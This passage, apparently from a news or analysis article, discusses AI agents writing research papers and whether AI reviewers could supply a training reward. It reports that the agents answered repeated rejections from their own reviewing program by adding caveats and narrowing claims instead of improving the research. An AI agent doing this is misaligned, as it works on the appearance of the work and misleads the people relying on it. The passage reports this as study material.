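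Reviews this thorough take an expert days, so they cannot supply the thousands of rewards that training needs. AI reviewers are much cheaper, and the agents had access to several. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research.

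Kirgis and colleagues see a possible training signal here, since the models seemed better at criticising research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. Even a program that reliably caught bad papers might be unable to tell a good paper from an important one, which human reviewers also find difficult. Giving the same program the original authors' papers to review, with the names removed, would at least show whether it can recognise good work.
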